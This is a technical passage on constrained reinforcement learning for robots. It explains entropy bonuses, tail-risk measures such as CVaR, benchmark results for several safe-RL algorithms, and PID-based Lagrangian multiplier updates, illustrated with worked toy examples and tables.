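1. A neural network reads the state $s$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each motor.
2. The program draws a random number $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. The function $\tanh$ squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, which is the range of motor commands.

PPO then raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse, with a limit on the change in each update. If precise actions earn more, $\sigma$ tends to shrink and the robot's movements become steadier. Two settings in CRAX work against this. The program adds 0.001 to $\sigma$ so that it never reaches zero, and PPO's objective includes a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is:

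$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\log \pi(a \mid s)].$$

In SAC, entropy is part of the goal itself. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, define the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big],$$

and summarise it as succeeding at the task while acting "as randomly as possible". The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), adjusts the temperature automatically so that average entropy matches a target.

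With a fixed entropy target, the policy stays random even after it has learned the task. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions, and lower values mean less random actions. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a common target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −2 for a robot with two motors. CRAX uses half that value, −1. Ignoring the squeezing step, a target of −1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each motor command, on a scale from −1 to 1. A robot driving along the edge of a hazard with that much noise will sometimes cross into it.

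Researchers can reduce the noise or preserve it. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) uses a target that falls during training, which makes the policy less random. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) keeps the temperature from falling below 0.018 in its work on an underwater robot, so the bonus never disappears.

Randomness in a policy can lower cost as well as raise it. In theory, SAC's ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the future reward and entropy expected after that action. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and a route through a hazard has a $Q$ that is 0.2 higher than a route around it. The ideal policy then drives through the hazard about 73% of the time, while a policy without randomness would drive through it every time. If the safe route had the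 higher $Q$ by the same amount, the ideal policy would enter the hazard about 27% of the time, and only because of randomness.

An entropy bonus can also change what the policy aims for. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built a small problem in which the agent first picks one of two states and then takes a final action between −1 and 1. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The good state is plainly better for reward, but the agent can succeed there only by being precise. At a temperature of 1, and ignoring a discount of 1%, the values including entropy are roughly

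$$\text{good: } 1 + \ln 0.2 \approx -0.61, \qquad \text{bad: } -1 + \ln 2 \approx -0.31.$$

The bad state has the higher value because the agent can act completely at random there. SAC therefore learned to choose it, while PPO chose the good state.

Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulated control tasks. When a fast vehicle began to leave its path, SAC steered it further off, whereas PPO braked and steered back. They measured reward, not safety costs, but if leaving the path were dangerous, SAC's entropy bonus would have made the vehicle less safe. However, the same bonus helped SAC find better solutions than PPO in three other tasks.

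The CRAX results suggest that randomness matters less than the absence of cost from the learner's objective. Tomilin and colleagues also tested SACLag, which adds an adjustable cost penalty to SAC and keeps the entropy bonus. It stayed within budget on all four tasks where SAC exceeded it, with costs of 5.4 in Goal and 0.4 in Velocity. They also varied the entropy bonus in a constrained version of PPO. In Reach, removing the bonus raised the average cost from 25.6 to 32.0, although they used only three seeds for each setting. Both results show that a learner can keep exploring at random and still have a low average cost. They don't show how much noise adds to the cost of an unconstrained learner, because the adjustable penalty can compensate for noise.

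### Testing with the mean action

During training, the robot carries out the randomly drawn actions. In tests, many researchers switch the randomness off and use $\tanh(\mu)$, the action at the centre of the distribution. *OASIS* (2026), which trains a navigation robot with SAC, chooses actions deterministically in evaluation. Testing this way is reasonable if the finished robot will also run without randomness, but it measures a different policy from the one that ran during training.

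Suppose the robot passes 50 hazards in an episode, and its central action would take it past each one with 10 cm to spare. Random actions shift its path by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 cm. It then clips a hazard on about 16% of passes. If each contact lasts four steps, the expected cost is

$$50 \times 0.16 \times 4 = 32.$$

The same network has a cost of 32 in training, which is over budget, and 0 in a test with central actions. The test can also show a higher cost than training. If the central action leads straight through the edge of a hazard, noise in training will make the robot miss the hazard on some passes.

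A published cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the agent chose its actions. In the main text, Tomilin and colleagues describe their costs as averages over evaluation episodes, but in an appendix they describe them as totals from training episodes. If the appendix is right, the costs in the table above include the effects of random actions.

### When the limit does not bind

A limit binds if a learner trained without it would exceed it. On level 1 of Height and Pathway, PPO, which has no constraint, finished with average costs of 20.2 and 15.0, both under the budget of 25. The four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked through training never exceeded the budget on these tasks. Because the limit didn't bind, the learners differed only in how much reward they earned.

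Pathway rewards the walker for moving forwards and staying upright, and a fall incurs cost, so maximising reward alone already discourages falling. The other source of cost is stepping in hazard zones. The maximum gap between zones shrinks from 6 metres at level 1 to 4 metres at level 2 and 2 metres at level 3, and PPO's cost rises from 15.0 to 21.8 and then 36.7. PPO's objective excludes cost at all three levels, but PPO exceeds the budget only when the hazards are close together.

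In Height, PPO stayed under the level 1 limit but SAC did not. SAC's entropy bonus may be responsible, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

Low cost may also mean that a learner is bad at the task. The only listed difference between the levels of Velocity is the speed limit, which PPO does not use, so all three levels should be the same problem for it. But its average rewards were 5,376, 5,966 and 2,583 at levels 1, 2 and 3. The low reward at level 3 suggests that the humanoid moved more slowly or fell sooner, which would explain why its cost was about half that of level 2 despite a stricter limit.

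### Subtracting cost at a fixed rate

The obvious remedy is to put cost into the objective. PPOCost, the fixed-weight agent in the earlier CRAX comparison, is PPO with a weight of 1.0 on cost in every task. It stayed within budget on seven of eight tasks at level 1 (88%), three at level 2 (38%) and two at level 3 (25%), more than PPO did at every level.

A fixed weight determines how much reward the agent loses per unit of cost, but it doesn't limit the total cost. A shortcut through a hazard is worthwhile whenever it gains more reward than the penalty takes away, so the total depends on how many such shortcuts the environment contains.

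The earlier shortcut earns 3 extra reward and adds 5 steps inside a hazard. At a weight of $w = 0.5$, the robot takes every such shortcut. Its cost is 20 in an episode with four of them, which is within the budget of 25, but 60 in an episode with twelve. At $w = 0.7$, it takes none and uses none of the budget. The best policy within the budget takes exactly five of the twelve, but no fixed weight makes that policy the only optimal one. At the threshold of $w = 0.6$, taking five shortcuts scores the same as taking any other number.

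Circle comes close to a pure case of this. PPOCost had the highest average reward minus average cost of all eight learners at each level, so it did well at what it was trained to do. Its cost was 11.9 at level 1, 9.3 at level 2 and 38.1 at level 3. The same penalty on cost left more than half the budget unused at the two easier levels and led to a violation at the hardest.

PPOCost fails differently on Push. On level 1, it earned a reward of 26.9 at a cost of 150.8, for a score (reward minus cost) of −123.9, while FOCOPS scored 39.9. The penalty weight was high enough for a safe policy to score far higher, but PPOCost didn't find one. A higher weight wouldn't necessarily have helped, because PPOCost was already failing to maximise its own objective.

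Tuning the weight for each task would probably improve PPOCost's results over those it got with a weight of 1.0 on every task, but each weight tried needs a complete training run with its own violations. Ray and colleagues add that even a weight that produces a safe policy at the end does not ensure that the agent is safe during training.

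## Why can a policy that is safe on average have very costly episodes?

After training, the policy is fixed, but its cost still varies from episode to episode with the environment's layout and with chance. A limit on expected cost applies only to the average, so individual episodes can exceed it.

### Clusters of unsafe steps

Two policies can have the same average cost and very different worst episodes. Suppose both run for 1,000 steps under a budget of 30. Under the scattered policy, every step has a 3% chance of a cost of 1, independently of the other steps. Its episodic cost has

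$$\text{mean } 1{,}000 \times 0.03 = 30, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 5.4.$$

A cost of 80 would be more than nine standard deviations above the mean. The chance of reaching it is less than one in a trillion.

The clustered policy incurs its cost in stretches of 20 consecutive steps, with an average of 1.5 stretches per episode. If stretches begin independently and at a constant rate, their number $N$ has a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The episodic cost is $20N$, so it has

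$$\text{mean } 20 \times 1.5 = 30, \qquad \text{standard deviation } 20 \times \sqrt{1.5} \approx 24.5.$$

In 6.6% of episodes, there are four or more stretches, which bring the cost to at least 80. Another 22% of episodes have zero cost. More generally, if the mean cost is $m$ and costs come in stretches of $L$ steps, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mL}$, so making the stretches four times as long doubles it for the same mean.

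A robot's unsafe steps tend to cluster because the robot needs several steps to cross a hazard and may get stuck in one. Tetteh and Fleming tracked the running cost of one policy per task over 40 episodes. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, cost kept building up over much of the episode, which suggests that stretches of unsafe steps lasted much longer than 20 steps or that many stretches occurred close together.

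Differences between layouts can also produce high-cost episodes. A policy may work in nine layouts out of ten and fail badly in the tenth, as in the earlier example, where 90 episodes had no cost and ten had a cost of 100.

### Chance constraints, value at risk and CVaR

A chance constraint limits how often an episode may exceed the budget:

$$P\big(C(\tau) > d\big) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, at most one episode in ten may exceed the budget $d$. The value at risk, $\text{VaR}_{\alpha}$, is the smallest cost that at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of episodes stay at or below, so $\text{VaR}_{0.1}$ is the 90th percentile of episode cost. Requiring $\text{VaR}_{\alpha} \le d$ is equivalent to a chance constraint with $\delta = \alpha$.

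Neither measure depends on how costly the remaining episodes are. The policy with ten episodes that cost 100 each satisfies the chance constraint for $\delta = 0.1$, and its $\text{VaR}_{0.1}$ is 0. Both would still be true if those ten episodes cost 1,000 each.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. If $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at percentile $u$, then

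$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\, du.$$

To estimate it from 100 test episodes, Tetteh and Fleming sort the costs from lowest to highest, $C_{(1)} \le \dots \le C_{(100)}$, and average the last ten:

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}.$$

The same policy has a mean cost of 10 but a worst-decile cost of 100. They call a policy tail-safe if its worst-decile cost is within the budget. This requirement is stricter than a limit on the mean and implies the 10% chance constraint, but a few episodes in the worst decile may still exceed the budget.

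| Measure | Scattered policy | Clustered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 30 | 30 |
| Episodes costing more than 30 | 45% | 44% |
| $\text{VaR}_{0.1}$ | 37 | 60 |
| $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ | 40 | 78 |

The violation rates are almost equal, but the clustered policy's worst-decile cost is nearly twice as high.

The mean cost limits how costly the worst episodes can be, but only loosely. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes cannot have a higher total cost than all the episodes together, so their average cost, $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$, is at most ten times the mean. A policy with a mean cost of 25 could therefore have a $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of 250.

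### The tails of standard constrained learners

Tetteh and Fleming measured worst-decile costs for five algorithms that constrain expected cost: CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), FOCOPS, and SAC-Lag, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, which are versions of SAC, TRPO and PPO with a multiplier on cost. The tasks used Safety-Gymnasium's Point robot, a simple robot with two motors. PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 are two levels of the Goal task, and in PointButton1 the robot must press the correct button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles.

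Each final policy ran for 100 test episodes with a budget of 25, using its mean action. The table averages the results over the available training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost | Multiple of budget | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
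| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |

No result was tail-safe, and worst-decile costs ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The 18.2 figure comes from a single run, and PointGoal1 is the only task with results for all five algorithms.

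Only CPO kept its average cost within the budget while exceeding it in its worst episodes. About 73% of its total cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes, and the other episodes had an average cost under 6. But its return was 2.9, against about 25 for three of the others, which means the robot rarely reached a goal. The other eight results exceeded the budget even on average, so their mean cost would have been enough to show that they were unsafe, though not how bad their worst episodes were.

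### Learners that constrain the tail

A learner that constrains CVaR needs an estimate of how costs are distributed. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, which builds such an estimate into SAC. It works as follows:

1. A network called the safety critic predicts the distribution of future discounted cost for each state and action. In an ordinary constrained version of SAC, it predicts only the mean.
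2. The program calculates the CVaR of that distribution.
3. The policy shifts towards actions with high predicted reward and low predicted CVaR, with a multiplier setting the weight on CVaR.
4. The multiplier rises when predicted CVaR is above the budget and falls when it is below.

The simplest critic predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the costs, which are assumed to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The CVaR for the worst tenth of episodes is then about $\mu + 1.75\sigma$. The policy with ten episodes at 100 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives about 63, but the true value is 100. The second type of critic avoids the Gaussian assumption by predicting the cost at any chosen percentile. The program then estimates CVaR by averaging the predictions for the highest percentiles.

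*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compared the two critics in a toy game where a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. When total costs were roughly Gaussian, policies trained with either critic kept the worst-decile cost within budget. In a second version, unsuccessful spies retired early, which split the costs into two groups, and only the percentile critic kept the worst-decile cost within budget.

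They also trained WCSAC in Safety Gym with ten seeds, this time limiting the average cost of the worst half of episodes to 25. The percentile version met this limit, with worst-half costs of 22.6 in PointGoal and 20.1 in CarButton, a harder task with a car-like robot. But its returns were 9.2 and 0.6, compared with 28.9 and 21.4 for unconstrained SAC. The Gaussian version had higher returns but exceeded the limit, with worst-half costs of 38.3 and 63.0. Its multiplier settled at a low value, apparently because the critic wrongly rated the policy as safe.

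*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) addresses this weakness by setting the multiplier from the CVaR of completed episodes, so an overoptimistic critic cannot switch off the penalty. According to Tetteh and Fleming, however, its main benchmark results include only mean cost, so its effect on the tail is unclear.

A learner that is too cautious may never find the safe route. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route normally costs 2, but it costs 20 if a guard is present, and the agent cannot observe the guard. The long route always costs 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route has an expected cost of

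$$0.85 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 20 = 4.7,$$

which is within the budget of 5, but its worst 5% of episodes cost 20. SAC-Lag took the short route in all ten runs. WCSAC, limiting the CVaR of the worst 5%, found the long route in six runs and got stuck without taking either route in the others. With a 10% chance of a guard, it found the long route in only three.

McCarthy and colleagues attributed this to WCSAC overestimating the long route's cost and exploring too little to correct the estimate. Their method, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), trains several critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. While collecting data, it shifts actions towards those that could have high reward and low tail cost. The final policy doesn't include this shift. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs at the higher guard probability and in eight at the lower.

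McCarthy and colleagues also tested it on shortened versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400 steps and a budget of 10, which allows the same rate of unsafe steps as 25 in 1,000. In PointGoal1, SAC-Lag had a reward of 35.1 and a worst-half cost of 25.4. WCSAC reduced that cost to 8.7 with a reward of 33.8, and ORAC reduced it to 8.9 with a reward of 34.2. Both therefore kept the cost of this milder tail within budget in navigation, with little loss of reward. ORAC's advantage over WCSAC was small and inconsistent. When the two learners limited the cost of the worst quarter in PointButton1, both exceeded the budget, ORAC with 12.7 and WCSAC with 11.4.

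Another approach starts from a different formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; C - t)\big] \Big\}.$$

For the policy with ten episodes at 100, setting $t = 0$ gives $0 + 10/0.1 = 100$, as before. Replacing the scaled maximum with other functions gives a family of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses this form because fixing $t$ and the multiplier turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward. PPO can then solve it while an outer loop adjusts $t$ and the multiplier.

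But their CVaR describes the worst individual steps, not the worst episodes. When each step costs 0 or 1, it depends only on how often costs occur, not on whether they cluster. The scattered and clustered policies both incur a cost on 3% of steps, so the costliest tenth of steps averages 0.3 for each. For such costs, limiting this CVaR amounts to setting a lower budget for the mean. This CVaR is more informative for graded quantities such as speed.

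Lee and colleagues report an average cost of zero over the last ten episodes in four tasks with the Point robot. Reward was lower than with unconstrained PPO in Button (2.6 versus 24.3), Circle (39.2 versus 60.2) and Goal (13.6 versus 21.9), but higher in Push (2.4 versus 0.9). Ten episodes are too few to rule out rare cost spikes. A policy with a 10% chance of a costly episode would still record zero cost in all ten 35% of the time.

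Much of the reward lost to a tail constraint may come from using policies that ignore the cost already incurred. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, calculated the best possible returns in a ten-step toy problem with a cost budget of 15. Policies that ignored past cost could earn 15.0 when the budget limited the mean cost over all episodes, 12.1 when it limited the worst half of episodes and 9.4 when it limited the worst tenth. Policies that took more risk after low early costs and less after high ones could earn 15.0, 14.4 and 13.9 under the same limits.

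### Why locomotion succeeded and navigation failed

Tetteh and Fleming tried to bring the worst decile within budget using stricter constraints. They trained 38 policies, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, with one run per configuration. The policies came from four families:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A network estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation. The policy pursues reward where it can and minimises predicted violations elsewhere.
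- **Budget as state (4 runs).** The policy observes the remaining budget and receives a penalty in place of reward once it has overspent.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The multiplier depends on the worst of the last ten training episodes, or on their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- **Percentile critic (9 runs).** The policy pays a penalty for the predicted tail cost of each action, as in WCSAC.

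As they tightened the constraints, return fell towards zero, but worst-decile cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. On PointButton1 it stayed between 200 and 420. None of the 16 constrained PointGoal1 policies they fully tested was tail-safe. They suggest the hazards lie where the robot needs to go, which makes it hard to penalise danger without also penalising progress.

Their next method, OQ-SAC, combines a percentile critic with ORAC's optimistic exploration and a fixed multiplier for each task. They tested it on four navigation tasks, including PointGoal2 and PointButton1 from the earlier tests, and on four locomotion tasks, where each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. The budget was again 25, and most results are averages of three runs.

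| Task | OQ-SAC return | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost | SAC-Lag return | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 70 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | −2.6 | 45 | 245 |
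| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | −0.3 | 49 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs of Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a worst-decile cost of 28.3. No learner was tail-safe in navigation. In PointPush1, OQ-SAC's worst-decile cost was about ten times its mean, the maximum possible, so practically all its cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes. As with CPO on PointGoal1, both PointPush1 results were safe on average but unsafe in the tail, and the robot had hardly learned the task.

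On the locomotion tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper, OQ-SAC remained tail-safe in every run when Tetteh and Fleming removed either its tail penalty or its optimistic exploration, though they never removed both together. Lowering the training budget for mean cost from 25 to 10 or 5 also made SAC-Lag tail-safe on both tasks, in one run each. Designers may therefore want to try a lower mean budget before building a more elaborate learner.

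Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often episodes are both safe and rewarding. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high returns. In PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. In PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but these made up only 7% of all episodes.

This describes the difference more than it explains it. A tail-safe policy must keep at least 90% of its episodes within budget, so if it also has a high return, safe and rewarding episodes will normally be common. Tetteh and Fleming call the pattern an association and acknowledge that every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so the cause could be any difference between the two kinds of task.

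To vary the difficulty within one task, they trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, using one run for each:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-decile cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Worst-decile cost rose with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards. The two-hazard policy had the highest share of episodes within budget, but the few that went over budget had very high costs.

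The result for one hazard suggests that flawed learning caused the costly episodes, at least in that arena. A robot should be able to drive around a single hazard with little loss of reward, and in 90% of episodes the trained robot stayed within budget with an average return of 28.0. The multiplier was fixed at 0.06, which may have been too low to make the robot avoid the hazard every time.

Short training may be another reason for the failures in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming used 1 million steps per run, or about 1,000 full-length episodes. McCarthy and colleagues, who kept high returns while controlling a milder tail, used 5 million steps in episodes of at most 400 steps, or at least 12,500 episodes. McCarthy and colleagues' tasks also had coarser time steps, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the extra training helped. Tetteh and Fleming's learners failed to control the tail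 in crowded arenas after 1 million steps, but another policy might still be able to.

### Predicting a costly episode

If some layouts are much more dangerous than others, an operator could identify them before the robot moves. The variance of episodic cost splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(C) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s_0]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(C \mid s_0)\big],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, including the layout. The first part comes from differences between starting states and is predictable in principle. The second comes from chance events later in the episode. If the same 10% of layouts always lead to a cost of 100, all the variance is in the first part. If every layout has a 10% chance of that cost, all of it is in the second. A list of episodic costs would look the same in both cases, so an experimenter must run the policy several times from each starting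 state to tell them apart.

Tetteh and Fleming used the same 100 random seeds to set up the test episodes for every policy. They could therefore have checked whether the same starting conditions were costly for different policies, but they don't report this comparison.

An episode's starting conditions can help predict rare failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a network, partly on data from the agent's own training, to estimate the probability that the agent will fail from given starting conditions. Testers then concentrate on the conditions with the highest estimates. This reduced the number of samples needed to find failures by factors of 198 and 3,100, which would be impossible if all starting conditions were equally dangerous. But predicting whether an agent will fail is simpler than predicting how far an episode will go over its budget.

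The early steps of an episode can help predict a safety violation later in it. *SMARLA* (2023) proposes a monitor that groups similar states and uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability of a violation as the episode unfolds. The monitor is meant to give warning early enough for a safety mechanism to intervene.

How much a monitor can learn from early costs depends on what causes them. Under the clustered policy, stretches begin at random, so past cost doesn't help predict future cost, but it still counts towards the total. An episode with two stretches in its first 500 steps has a 17% chance of reaching a total of 80, compared with 0.7% for an episode with none. Early costs are much more informative when the layout causes them and they build up steadily. An episode heading for a total of 100 will then have a cost of about 10 by step 100,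 while a safe one will still be at zero.

Some cost spikes have no warning signs. In the guarded maze, the agent can learn that the short route is risky, but nothing it observes beforehand shows whether the guard is there, so its safest option is to avoid that route. McCarthy and colleagues also tested a simulated building where power cuts happen at random, whatever the policy does, but a policy can limit the damage by keeping energy in the battery. There, ORAC's worst 5% of episodes had an average cost of 703, within the budget of 720, while SAC-Lag's averaged 861. But ORAC's reward was much lower, at −1,299 compared with −606.

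## Why do constrained learners still overshoot during training?

The high-cost episodes in the previous section came from policies that had stopped changing. During training, the policy changes every few episodes, and its average cost can climb far above the budget before the learner brings it back down. This happens even with methods built to enforce the budget, because they correct the policy in response to an estimate of its cost, and the correction is often late, too large or too small.

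### The Lagrangian method

The most common constrained learners, including PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. They train the policy to maximise the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the multiplier. With a constant $\lambda$ this would be the fixed penalty of the earlier sections. Instead, the learner updates $\lambda$ after each round of training:

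$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier moves. In each round, the learner collects some episodes, averages their costs, updates $\lambda$, and then adjusts the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

At the right value of $\lambda$, reward and the penalty balance when the robot's cumulative risk equals the budget. That value shifts as the robot improves, because a fast robot may gain much more from cutting through hazards than one that can barely steer.

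As long as $\lambda$ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of all past violations, where cost below the budget counts as a negative violation. That sum is small when cost first exceeds the budget, so the penalty is weak while cost is rising. The sum keeps growing until cost returns to the budget, so the penalty peaks when the learner no longer needs to reduce cost. This pushes cost well below the budget, and $\lambda$ starts to fall only once cost is under the budget.

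Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier by adding up past errors, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out this connection in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. In their experiments, the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They also note that convergence proofs for these methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. The policy may therefore violate the constraint for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

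### A toy model of overshoot

A toy model with invented numbers shows the delay. Suppose that learning to earn more reward raises the average episodic cost by 5 per round, and that the penalty lowers it by $\lambda$. With a budget of 25 and a learning rate of 0.1,

$$C_{k+1} = C_k + 5 - \lambda_k, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + 0.1\,(C_{k+1} - 25)\big).$$

The two forces balance at $\lambda = 5$. Training starts with a cost of 15 and a multiplier of 0. The last column shows the cost under a modified penalty, explained below.

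| Round | Cost | Multiplier | Cost with modified penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 0.5 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 38.1 | 2.8 | 32.3 |
| 7 | 41.0 | 5.9 | 30.8 |
| 9 | 37.7 | 8.7 | 28.7 |
| 12 | 24.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 |
| 17 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 25.2 |
| 22 | 26.0 | 0.1 | 25.0 |
| 27 | 40.8 | 6.2 | 25.0 |

Cost peaks at 41 in round 7. When cost falls back to the budget in round 12, the multiplier is 10, twice the value that would hold cost steady, so cost keeps falling to 9. The multiplier then declines to zero, and the cycle repeats about every 20 rounds indefinitely.

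Raising the multiplier's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 helps only in part. It lowers the first peak to 33 and halves the length of the cycle, but the multiplier still swings between 0 and 10, so the policy alternates between no penalty and twice the penalty required.

The modified penalty adds half of the current violation to the multiplier:

$$\text{penalty}_k = \lambda_k + 0.5\,\max(0,\; C_k - 25).$$

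It responds as soon as cost exceeds the budget and relaxes as cost falls. The peak drops to about 32, and cost then settles at 25.

Some overshoot remains because the multiplier must still rise from 0 to 5, and only violations can raise it. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes 50 units of excess cost, however the learner spreads them over the rounds. Without the extra term, the first overshoot totals about 100 units, and more overshoots follow.

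### PID control

Stooke and colleagues introduced this remedy to constrained reinforcement learning. They borrowed PID control (proportional, integral and derivative), one of the most widely used techniques in control engineering. Their rule recomputes the multiplier in each round from three quantities:

$$\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k),$$
$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big).$$

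The proportional term $K_P\Delta_k$ depends on the present violation, as in the modified toy penalty. The integral term $K_I I_k$ is the ordinary multiplier, which is still necessary to hold cost at the budget once the violation has gone. The derivative term depends on the latest rise in cost, so it can act before cost reaches the budget. It is zero when cost falls, so it doesn't slow a recovery. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the standard method.

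The mathematical argument for the proportional term starts from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. In continuous time, the policy's parameters $x$ under an ordinary multiplier follow

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \eta\,g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0,$$

where $g$ is the violation. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters towards the budget and the matrix $A$ acts as friction. If there is little friction, the weight swings back and forth before it settles. Proportional control adds $K_P\nabla g\nabla g^{\top}$ to $A$. That matrix is never negative, so it can only add friction. Stooke and colleagues left a fuller analysis, including how to choose the three strengths, to later work.

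The rule was tested with PPO in Safety Gym, on robots ranging from the simple Point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. The standard Lagrangian method oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments. Adding a proportional term damped the swings in Doggo's button-pressing task at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. In four environments, with four runs per setting, it also reduced the total positive violation over training for nearly every value of $K_I$ below 0.1.

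Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. A fast integral term alone kept Doggo's cost steady but lowered its return, because the penalty swung between extremes, much as in the toy model at 0.4. With a proportional term and a moderate $K_I$, the penalty stayed fairly level and the robot could keep learning the task. In the same environment, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the budget.

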